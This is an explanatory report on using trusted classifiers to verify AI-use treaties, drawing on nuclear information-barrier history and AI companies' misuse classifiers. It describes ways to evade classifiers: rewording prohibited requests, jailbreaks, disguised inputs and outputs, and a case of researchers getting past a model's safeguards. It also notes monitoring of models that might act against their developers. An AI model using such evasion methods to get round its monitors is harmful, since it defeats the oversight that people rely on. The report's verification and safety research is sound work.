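# Trusted classifiers for verifying AI treaties without disclosing what the AI was used for

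## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In the debate about AI treaties, a trusted classifier is a program that two rival states would both rely on to check whether one of them is keeping its promises. It would run inside that state's data centres, sort everything that goes into and comes out of the AI models there into permitted and prohibited, and send the other state only a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. Nobody has built such a system, and as of early December 2026 no treaty provides for one. The proposal comes from a short appendix entry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

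The proposal is meant to solve the problem of verifying a ban on certain uses of AI. Inspectors can verify a limit on missiles by counting them, but they can't verify a ban on uses by inspecting models or chips. The same model on the same chips can draft a tax letter and then write code to shut down a foreign power grid. Only the text of the two exchanges distinguishes them, so checking the ban requires examining how the model is used. But the record of what a country asks its AI models is among its most sensitive data, and can include military plans, companies' source code, and citizens' questions about their health. It is hard to imagine a government handing that record to a rival, or signing a treaty that required it to.

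*Inference* means running a finished model, as opposed to training it. Each inference takes an input (a question, a document, an instruction) and gives an output, and the two together make up one *exchange*. A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into fixed categories, such as an email spam filter. The treaty's *prohibited categories* are the kinds of AI use it bans, as written into the classifier. The *verifier* is the state that wants assurance, and the *inspected state* is the one whose AI use is under scrutiny. The classifier's answer is its *verdict*, and a non-compliant verdict on one exchange or a batch of them is a *flag*.

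A classifier can miss a real violation (a false negative) or flag a permitted exchange (a false positive). Its *sensitivity* is the share of real violations that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of permitted exchanges that it flags. Both rates cover only the traffic that the classifier processes. *Coverage* is the share of the inspected state's AI use that reaches the classifier. If coverage is 50%, even a classifier that makes no errors leaves half of that use unchecked.

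Even a small error rate matters when a classifier has to check a large volume of traffic. A hypothetical inspected state with 200,000 AI chips, called the reference fleet here, might answer about 17 billion requests a day, or nearly 200,000 a second. If a person needed one minute per exchange, reading a day's traffic would take some 35 million people working eight hours each, so a program has to do the first pass. If the state slipped 1,000 prohibited requests a day into the traffic, a classifier that caught half of them (a sensitivity of 50 per cent) and wrongly flagged one permitted exchange in a million would raise about 500 true flags and 17,000 false ones a day. Roughly one flag in 35 would be real. These rates are invented, but whenever violations are rare, most flags will be false unless the false positive rate is extraordinarily low.

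Researchers have given more attention to checks on hardware, but these cannot show what an AI was used for. Scher and Thiergart describe ways to establish where chips are, using either inspectors who count them and install cameras, or chips whose response times to servers around the world reveal their rough location. To show that it is not training a large new model, a data centre could account for its chip-hours and let the verifier re-run a sample of the declared work. It could also limit the bandwidth between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that a model's answers can pass but not the far larger streams of numbers that chips exchange during training. Checks like these suit a treaty that caps the scale of AI development, such as the one MIRI has drafted. In that draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size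 of training runs and curbing dangerous AI research, while people keep access to current, safe applications. But a bandwidth limit is designed to allow inference, and chips answering questions look much the same from outside whether the questions concern crop yields or nerve agents. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on training in 2024, but allowed that international coordination might later have to focus on inference.

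### How the classifier would work

Scher and Thiergart call the verifying state X and the inspected state Y. They have the verifier develop the classifier but do not argue for this choice. The obvious reason is that a state that wrote the classifier for its own inspection could leave gaps where it planned to cheat. The inspected state must then run the classifier on its models' inputs and outputs, which stay where they are.

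In return, the inspected state can check how much information the program can send back. Scher and Thiergart envision a message as small as "permitted" or "not permitted". This limit is meant to keep the verifier from using the program to spy, and it resembles an older idea in nuclear arms control, where instruments measure a secret object but display only a red or green light. However, it restricts only the amount of information that leaves. The verifier decides what the program flags, and therefore what each flag means, so even a tiny message can still reveal something valuable.

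Scher and Thiergart want the classifier and its judgments obfuscated, so that the inspected state can run the program without learning how it decides or what it decided. Otherwise a cheating state could reword its prohibited requests until they passed. It could use the code to work out the right wording in advance, or find it by trial and error if it saw the verdicts. They regard hiding this information as a standard problem, like protecting a company's proprietary code or model.

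The inspected state has to satisfy itself about the output of a program it is not allowed to examine, and the appendix entry gives no method for doing so. One plausible solution is to restrict what can leave the building. If the only line out carries one agreed signal at agreed times, the inspected state needs to know less about what produces the signal.

A flag from the classifier leads to further inspection, and humans decide whether the treaty has been broken. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee examine the suspect exchange on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to any outside network.

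In the same report, Scher and Thiergart also sketch a version in which an international body approves the classifier. They give this difference too little attention. If both states sit on that body, the program would be easier to accept because the inspected state's own experts could check it for hidden tricks. But people who answer to that state would then know how the program works, which the obfuscation was meant to prevent.

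### What its authors expected to be easy and hard

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the classifier's feasibility as "medium" and estimated that research and development would take one to two years. They call their feasibility figures rough. They were optimistic mainly because companies already ran something very similar. ChatGPT and Claude had secondary filters for prohibited content, separate from the model's own refusals, and hundreds to thousands of experts knew how to build them. They also expected the classifier to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the inference it checks. For the reference fleet, 10 per cent would be the work of about 20,000 chips, if cost is proportional to chip time. Developers have their own reasons to reduce this cost, because they use such classifiers to catch misuse and to monitor models that might act against their developers' intentions.

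The comparison with company filters only partly supports the estimate. A company runs its filter on its own machines, sees the traffic, and can patch the filter when users find a way around it. Under a treaty, the suspected party runs the machines and has the resources of a state.

Scher and Thiergart name as one major hurdle the need to pass all relevant inputs and outputs through the classifier. They suggest keeping the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, inside the data centre and closely monitoring every chip there. If the weights left, someone could run a copy elsewhere unobserved. For the monitoring, they point to Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) mechanisms, in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip and controls what it may do, for instance inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Such a chip could be set to process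 a batch of inputs only after receiving an authorisation showing that the classifier had processed the batch.

A related mechanism would provide evidence that the right classifier is running. In one example, a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner, signs a statement that the approved classifier has run on the inputs and outputs. The AI chips compute only when they receive that signature. The verifier could also re-run part of the declared work and compare the classifier's results.

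Scher and Thiergart estimated these parts separately, and the separate figures change the picture:

| Part of the system | Feasibility (2024 estimate) | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that runs on inputs and outputs | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Evidence that the classifier is running | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Weights that cannot leave their data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Restrictions built into nearly all AI chips | Medium | 2–6 years |

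A treaty would need the classifier, evidence that it is running, and a way to confine the weights, so it would have to wait for whichever takes longest to develop. The estimate of one to two years covers only the classifier. Restrictions on nearly all the world's chips may not be necessary if the weights are secure, but they would help against a hidden copy of the weights. By November 2026, two years had passed without such a system, but this is only weak evidence against the estimate because the research and development period starts when someone funds the work.

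Defining what a treaty prohibits is also difficult. Scher and Thiergart compare a rule against any inputs or outputs about cybersecurity with a rule against offensive cyber operations. A classifier can enforce the broad rule fairly easily because it only has to recognise a subject. To enforce the narrow rule, it has to recognise a purpose, and an attacker looking for a flaw in software may word a request just as an engineer trying to fix it would. But few states would sign a treaty with the broad rule, because they would have to give up using AI to defend their own networks.

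According to the proposal, false negatives are less of a concern. Low sensitivity might be acceptable because an effective violation would probably take many queries, and discovering even one would be serious.

False positives also cause a problem when flagged queries are checked. Scher and Thiergart call this checking critical, because the classifier will probably not be perfectly reliable, but they concede that it may be difficult, for political and security reasons, to do it without leaking sensitive information. In the reference fleet, with the error rates assumed above, the committee would read about 34 innocent exchanges for every real violation, and any of those innocent exchanges might contain the kind of secret the classifier was meant to protect. The design keeps the verifier away from the data until a query is flagged, and then depends on people whom both sides must trust.

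States could also limit how AI is used without a classifier. They could agree to train their models to refuse any help with breaking international agreements. Scher and Thiergart thought this cheap enough to be worth trying even in a weak form, but estimated the time needed at "1–100? years", since users could still get around the rules of 2024 models and nobody knew how hard the problem would become with more capable ones. States could also keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or remove it from the model after training. Scher and Thiergart judged the removal techniques of the time insufficient, and warned that an advanced model might infer the missing knowledge. A separate classifier has the advantage that it need not depend on the monitored model behaving well. It is one form of what they call AI-powered zero-knowledge work, in which an AI system processes sensitive data and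 releases only a harmless result. They caution that a model capable enough for such work may not be trustworthy enough to be given it, a concern that also applies to classifiers.

### Where governments stand

Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will. In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China began high-level talks on AI risk, but the topics were more modest than inspecting each other's AI use.

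On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except in what they call the dialogue. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump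 administration's term for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it an AI dialogue. Both describe its purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

The next session, due in November, was not expected to cover verification of use either. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed three likely directions in its preview, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: common standards for classifying AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI in wider exchanges that include more countries. The account stressed that the two sides first had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Defining any prohibited category would raise a similar problem. The account also called for consequences if a side failed to report, but did not describe how the other side would find out.

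On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

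The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November came closer to a rule about use. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not describe how compliance would be checked. A trusted classifier would be poorly suited to checking it. The classifier could perhaps recognise that a model was choosing targets, but it could not tell whether an officer then weighed the model's advice or merely pressed a button, because that happens outside the text the classifier reads.

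Five days later the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation on AI safety, published a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how goals for governing AI can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discuss three complementary ways of verifying such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They do not single out the trusted classifier in their summary of these approaches. It would probably draw on all three, since it needs people to examine flags, technical proof that the program ran, and control over the data centre. Shih and colleagues are more reserved about readiness than Scher and Thiergart were two years earlier. They give no dates, and they say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research,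 testing and work with public authorities and industry.

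## What did nuclear arms control learn from instruments that show only a red or green light?

Since the 1980s, nuclear weapons specialists have worked on a version of the same problem, in which one state wants to check an object that another state cannot let it see. Several of the red-or-green-light instruments they built worked well in demonstrations, but no treaty has used one. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that the only radiation detector any nuclear weapons treaty has used is a simple neutron counter. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors used it to tell the permitted SS-25 missile, which carried one warhead, from the banned SS-20, which carried three. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, they used it to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear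 gave off no more neutrons than an agreed limit.

These treaties needed so little because they limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that a treaty that also covered warheads in storage could not rely on those counts alone. Inspectors would have to establish that an object in a sealed container was a warhead, because otherwise a state could hand over dummies for dismantling and keep the weapons.

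### Measuring a secret behind a barrier

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that pass through the wall of a container, so a good detector outside can measure the amount and grade of the plutonium. For a warhead, those figures are secret. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* states that any useful radiation measurement of a classified object gives a classified result. The inspected state, which specialists call the *host*, also has a legal reason for secrecy, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons.

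MacArthur, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, was writing for the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 to design a way of monitoring plutonium from weapons programmes. Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants first looked for an instrument that could not collect secret information. They found none, so they settled on sensitive detectors behind an *information barrier*, a set of hardware, software and procedures that lets an instrument measure secret data but display only an agreed, non-secret result.

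Such a system has to meet three competing requirements: it must release no classified information, let inspectors reach credible conclusions of their own, and work reliably for its intended lifetime. Engineers knew how to build a reliable instrument that either protected classified information or convinced inspectors. According to MacArthur, nobody had thoroughly studied how to meet all three requirements at once.

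MacArthur's main advice is to keep everything simple. Each module should have a single function, so that both sides can test it separately. Several simple layers of protection are better than one complicated shell, because then no single fault can release a secret. The instrument should also collect as little secret data as possible. Inside the barrier, it compares the secret measurement with a threshold that both sides know. A light outside the barrier then shows both sides green if the result is consistent with the host's declaration, or red if it is not. The instrument's design is also open, which MacArthur considers necessary if all parties are to share it in full.

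### Attributes and templates

An *attribute* is a characteristic that both sides agree the object should have. The AVNG, an instrument that Russian scientists built at Sarov with American support, checks three attributes and has a separate light for each. According to *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, a gamma-ray detector first checks for the energies characteristic of plutonium. It then measures the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, and a ratio below 0.1 indicates weapons-grade material. Finally, the instrument calculates the plutonium's mass, which must exceed 2 kilograms. This step requires the isotopic ratio because the neutron counter responds mainly to plutonium-240.

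*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes a three-day demonstration at Sarov in June 2009, which American observers followed. A 3.5-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.07 turned all three lights green. The instrument also showed the right pattern for two 1-kilogram sources, one of weapons grade and one not, and for an imitation that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. When the operators opened a door during a secret measurement, the instrument shut down as designed. They also had a fourth source, of 2 kilograms with a ratio of 0.10, which lay right on both thresholds, but the paper lists no run with it, so the reported runs covered only the easy cases.

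To use the AVNG, the parties must agree on which attributes to measure and a threshold for each. A green light does not prove that the object is a warhead, because 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in any shape would pass. The Trilateral participants accepted this limitation. Shea explains that identifying warheads would have raised far greater security concerns and required templates that the IAEA could trust.

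A *template* is the recorded radiation fingerprint of a reference weapon. The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed around 2000, compares each object with a template. TRIS sorts gamma rays into 16 energy groups, which Seager (2007) lists in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*. The comparison ignores two groups and allows each of the others a fixed margin, from 1 per cent where plutonium-239 is prominent to 30 per cent where the amount of uranium-232 varies between weapons. Yan and Glaser report that TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex, an American weapons plant.

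With a template, the parties don't have to agree on how much plutonium a warhead contains, but they must agree on how to compare two measurements and, above all, on a reference object that everyone believes is genuine. Specialists call this object the "golden warhead". If the host supplied a fake at the start, every later fake of the same design would pass. Inspectors could choose the reference at random from missiles on active duty, since a state would take a great risk by arming those with dummies. The parties must then protect the template for years. TRIS signs it digitally with a key made from random numbers supplied by both the host and the inspectors, so they can detect any later change. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. But a template covers only one type of weapon, and it contains secret information that someone has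 to store.

### Why both sides struggled to trust the same box

The host must know that the instrument leaks no secrets, whether through the light itself or through a side channel such as stray radio signals. The inspectors must know that the light is accurate and that no hidden trapdoor makes the instrument pass a fake. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz calls the host's check *certification* and the inspectors' check *authentication*. Both checks confirm that the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing more. Confirming that it does nothing more is the harder part, because tests can show that the light turns green for plutonium but cannot rule out a trigger that nobody thought to test.

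Inspectors are at a further disadvantage if the host supplies the equipment. Inspectors brought their own detectors under the INF Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, but Seager expects hosts to supply the detectors in future. Sandia's designers compensated by giving inspectors all the source code, a way to check that the installed program matches a trusted copy, and a scanner that can reveal holes that were drilled in the instrument's welded case and then plugged.

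In August 2000, American experts measured a real US weapon component at Los Alamos in front of a Russian delegation. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, reports that the instrument confirmed six attributes in about an hour, and that the United States had certified that it would protect secrets. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the visitors could examine the equipment and choose a sample for remeasurement. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, know of one American information barrier certified for use on a classified object in the presence of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it. The paper also reports that nobody had yet successfully authenticated any information barrier, some twenty years after the first prototypes.

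Between 2005 and 2008, one American team tried to avoid the problem by using commercial parts, including a version of Windows XP, reasoning that neither side would have tampered with mass-market products. White concluded that this made the instrument easier to build but harder to authenticate. Commercial products have many functions that are unnecessary for verifying a treaty, and their makers rarely publish the designs.

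### The remedies and how far they got

The AVNG's builders gave it two modes. In the open mode, which works only with non-secret test material, a screen shows the full measurement. In the closed mode, inspectors see only the lights. A good result in the open mode is reassuring only if the instrument behaves the same way in the closed mode, so the builders kept information about the mode from reaching the measuring computer. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how a separate control computer read grooves on the container that marked its contents as non-secret. Data could flow only from the measuring computer to the control computer. At the 2009 demonstration, the operators filled in the groove on a test container so that the instrument would treat its contents as secret, and measured the same plutonium in both modes.

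The American observers saw all this on video, from a conference room outside the secure area. To check that the video was genuine, they asked by telephone for the operators to wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in that day's video. Thron and colleagues think such measures can increase confidence but will generally not produce certainty.

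Another remedy is to divide the instrument between the parties. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles secret data while the inspectors supply the program that runs on it. Each side also brings its own display unit. The inspectors then know what the program should compute, and the host controls every physical route by which data could leave. This is the nuclear design closest to the trusted classifier, which the verifier would write and the inspected state would run. It is still a design concept, with no record of use in an inspection.

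Physicists at Princeton tried to avoid measuring the secret in the first place. They borrowed the idea of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In Philippe, Goldston and colleagues' *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), the detectors are tubes in which passing neutrons leave bubbles. Suppose that a detector would collect N bubbles with nothing in front of it, and only T behind the reference warhead. The host secretly preloads it with N − T bubbles. If the inspected object matches the reference, it adds T more, and the total is

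(N − T) + T = N

at every position, which is what the inspectors would have seen with no warhead there at all. The random scatter around N carries no information either, because it has the same distribution whatever the value of T. To keep the host from preparing a special preload for a fake, the inspectors decide at random which detectors go with the reference and which with the inspected objects.

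Philippe and colleagues tested this on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, with N at about 1,200. They could easily detect a reversed pattern or an added or missing steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium gave a weaker signal, which they thought called for repeated tests or a stricter criterion. The method still needs a genuine reference warhead, and it protects only an honest host, since a mismatch reveals something about the objects. Later experiments have made physical methods more sensitive to isotopes. In the newest, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built a proof-of-concept circuit from simple analog parts that counts neutrons only within chosen energy windows (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026).

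Glaser and colleagues suggest keeping less information secret instead. They store a template of 12 numbers on a punched card and publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that would no longer match if anyone altered the card. The host can lay a mask with holes over the card to reveal only some of the digits. A 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball matched its template in all 100 measurements. If a state were willing to publish the whole template, no barrier would be necessary, but Glaser and colleagues do not assess how likely that is.

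These technical problems are not the only reason no treaty has used the instruments. The Trilateral working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical obstacle to IAEA verification, and Shea blames the end of the initiative on the incoming Bush administration and a less supportive Putin government. Russia and the United States left the next step to separate agreements with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP.

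### What carries over to AI

A treaty on AI use could adopt much of the engineering, including one-way data flow, a very small output, random choices by the inspectors and shared supply of the equipment. MacArthur's advice to collect as little secret data as possible would be harder to follow, because a classifier has to read the full text of an exchange to judge its purpose, whereas TRIS needs only 16 numbers from a warhead.

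A larger difference is what the instrument measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts can validate the physical measurements used in nuclear verification against objective standards, but that nothing equivalent can detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. The contrast is fair, although the parties also had to negotiate the nuclear standards. The AVNG's mass threshold was 2 kilograms, while the American instrument of August 2000 used 500 grams. But once the parties agree on a number, competent laboratories should agree on whether a lump of plutonium exceeds it. No such number can determine whether a request to find software flaws serves attack or defence. Comparing requests with a template would help little, because prohibited requests can differ in almost every word, whereas warheads of one type are nearly identical.

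The proposed classifier also departs from the nuclear rule that both sides may know everything about the instrument except the data inside it, because the inspected state must not learn how the classifier decides. Even an open mode like the AVNG's would be risky, because test exchanges that gave the inspected state confidence in the program would also help it find wordings that the classifier would pass.

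One nuclear proposal involves a similar kind of secrecy. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023) proposes that a neural network compare a warhead with a template, using encrypted measurements. An independent authority would own the algorithm and limit both sides' access to it, so that neither could find and exploit its weaknesses. The full network was right in 93.8 per cent of 32 simulated comparisons, but it ran on unencrypted data. Because of the limits of the encryption software, only a much smaller version could run on encrypted data. The host and the inspectors could test the network a limited number of times, but beyond that they would have to trust the authority.

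## How would a treaty's prohibitions become a classifier, and how well would it recognise violations?

To train a trusted classifier, someone must first turn a treaty's prohibitions into rules precise enough for a program to apply to billions of exchanges. AI companies already do this with their usage policies, and their results are the best available evidence on how well such a classifier would recognise violations. The results are good and have improved quickly. But the companies tested their classifiers against people who only sent requests to a model, whereas the party with a reason to cheat on a treaty owns the model and runs the data centre.

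### Writing the prohibited categories

The narrower of Scher and Thiergart's two example rules, which bans offensive cyber operations but not the whole subject of cybersecurity, is the harder one. A rulebook since published by the American AI company Anthropic illustrates the difficulty. It governs the classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, and sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. Prohibited uses include ransomware, spyware and the sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual uses include writing exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) and penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a system, normally with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Scanning publicly accessible systems is a low-risk dual use, and fixing known flaws is benign.

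A ban on offensive operations would depend mostly on the high-risk category. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work every day, and that whether it is legitimate or harmful depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization." The text of an exchange rarely shows either. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category in Fable 5 until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users, and refers vetted specialists to a less capable model.

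A treaty could not rely on vetting of this kind, because the government that authorises the inspected state's cyber command is the party under suspicion. Negotiators could instead ban attacks on computers in other countries, regardless of authorisation. The classifier would then have to identify whose computers were being attacked, but an operator can describe a foreign network as its own.

The rulebook also contains a boundary that shifts as other tools improve. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, while allowing it to find many of the rest. The company's draft scale for rating *jailbreaks* (ways of prompting a model that make its safeguards fail) uses the same principle. The scale would rate a jailbreak as severe if it had led a model to the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find that flaw. The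 same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. If a treaty defined a category this way, the two states would have to keep agreeing on what is widely available.

Rival states could expect disputes like the one between Anthropic and the US government over Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and the classifiers block such borderline behaviour only as a precaution. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. This took 18 days even though the two parties could examine the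 same evidence and had worked together for months. Rival states arguing over a flag would have less evidence and less goodwill.

Nuclear weapons design seems easier to classify, because most violations can be recognised from their subject alone and few people outside weapons laboratories need to discuss it in detail. But both the United States and China have such laboratories, so a treaty between them would have to specify what the laboratories may still ask an AI. The rulebook would also be sensitive, since anyone who read a precise list of what to look for would learn which details matter in a bomb. Scher and Thiergart saw the same risk in a proposal to keep dangerous knowledge out of training data, because countries would first have to define that knowledge, and the definition could help to spread it.

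The category closest to current treaty proposals is banned AI research, which MIRI's draft treaty would restrict. Fable 5 has a classifier for a similar category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the classifier targets the development of frontier language models, such as writing the software for a model's main training run, building infrastructure for training across many machines, or designing AI chips. The company's support page adds low-level code for certain non-standard chips. These subjects have a recognisable technical vocabulary, so a classifier has less need to guess at purpose. However, violations would be harder to recognise under a treaty that allows small training runs and bans large ones, because much of the code is the same for both and the text may not reveal how many chips will run it.

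Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this classifier to affect about 0.03 per cent of its traffic. In the reference fleet, that would be about 5 million requests a day, and probably more if the fleet served a country's AI laboratories. Unusually, users at launch got no notice when the classifier acted, only less effective help from the model. Researchers objected that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them that it won't, and Anthropic soon made the intervention visible. A treaty classifier would also have to act without notice, because the inspected state is not supposed to learn the verdicts, but it would only report on the exchange and would not change the model's answer.

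### The classifier built with the US nuclear weapons agency

Anthropic has also built a classifier with a government body that could not share its secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, began testing Claude in a secure environment in April 2024. Anthropic reports that after a year of testing, the agency drew up a list of risk indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a security classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic, which then used it to build the classifier.

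The NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on *synthetic* examples, meaning made-up exchanges, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic took sample prompts from the NNSA, generated several hundred more, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts. Two states could use the same procedure to develop a treaty classifier without exchanging any real traffic. They would find it harder to agree on the list of indicators, since the NNSA only had to make its own safe for an American company to read.

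In 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed violation, the 3.8 per cent of all prompts that it mislabelled were the same prompts as the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts that it missed. Concerning prompts therefore made up about 73 per cent of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign.

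A test with no false flags on 80 benign prompts is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the rate assumed for the reference fleet, a tester would need about 3 million benign exchanges without a false flag. An AI company could generate that many, but making them as varied as real traffic would be much harder.

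Real traffic did turn out to be different. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of its users' conversations, events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed the news. A separate system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates for live traffic.

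As the false flags over the Middle East suggest, an international crisis changes what people ask an AI about. A classifier would therefore probably raise the most false flags when an accusation of cheating could do the most damage. Anthropic discovered the problem because its staff could examine the flagged conversations. A verifier that received only verdicts would see a sudden rise in reported violations and couldn't check whether they were real.

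### Reading everything at low cost

The NNSA classifier screened only part of the traffic, and for only one subject. A treaty classifier would have to screen all traffic, possibly for several prohibited categories. Anthropic's work on *Constitutional Classifiers*, which guard its models against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, shows how developers can do this with little computation.

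The "constitution" is a rulebook in ordinary language. It might allow help with college chemistry homework but prohibit help making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Developers use the rules to generate many synthetic examples of permitted and prohibited exchanges, then train a language model to tell them apart. This method suits a treaty well because, if the parties amend a category, they can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting to collect real violations.

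The first generation, from 2025, had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic reports that it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It also increased the computing needed by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse an additional 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. In a public contest with cash rewards, participants found one *universal* jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the prohibited questions in a field.

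Further testing exposed a weakness in judging inputs and outputs separately. Some attackers disguised the request, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. A serious failure was an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions about such weapons. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. That is about half the rate, although two failures are too few for a precise estimate. The exchange classifier also cost 50 per cent more to run.

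Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute required with a *cascade*. A small model screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a second model roughly three times its size. The small model cannot refuse a request by itself, so it can be set to flag traffic on weaker evidence. Together with other efficiency improvements, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

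Most of the remaining savings came from *activation probes*. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes, a language model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

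Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values that the developers fit to labelled examples, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A probe needs few operations of its own because the model has already done most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

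They made two changes to the training so that the probe could judge an exchange while the model was still writing. They averaged its score over 16 tokens, because otherwise one odd word could cause a flag. They also gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise, the training would have penalised the probe for rating an innocent opening as innocent when the exchange later became harmful.

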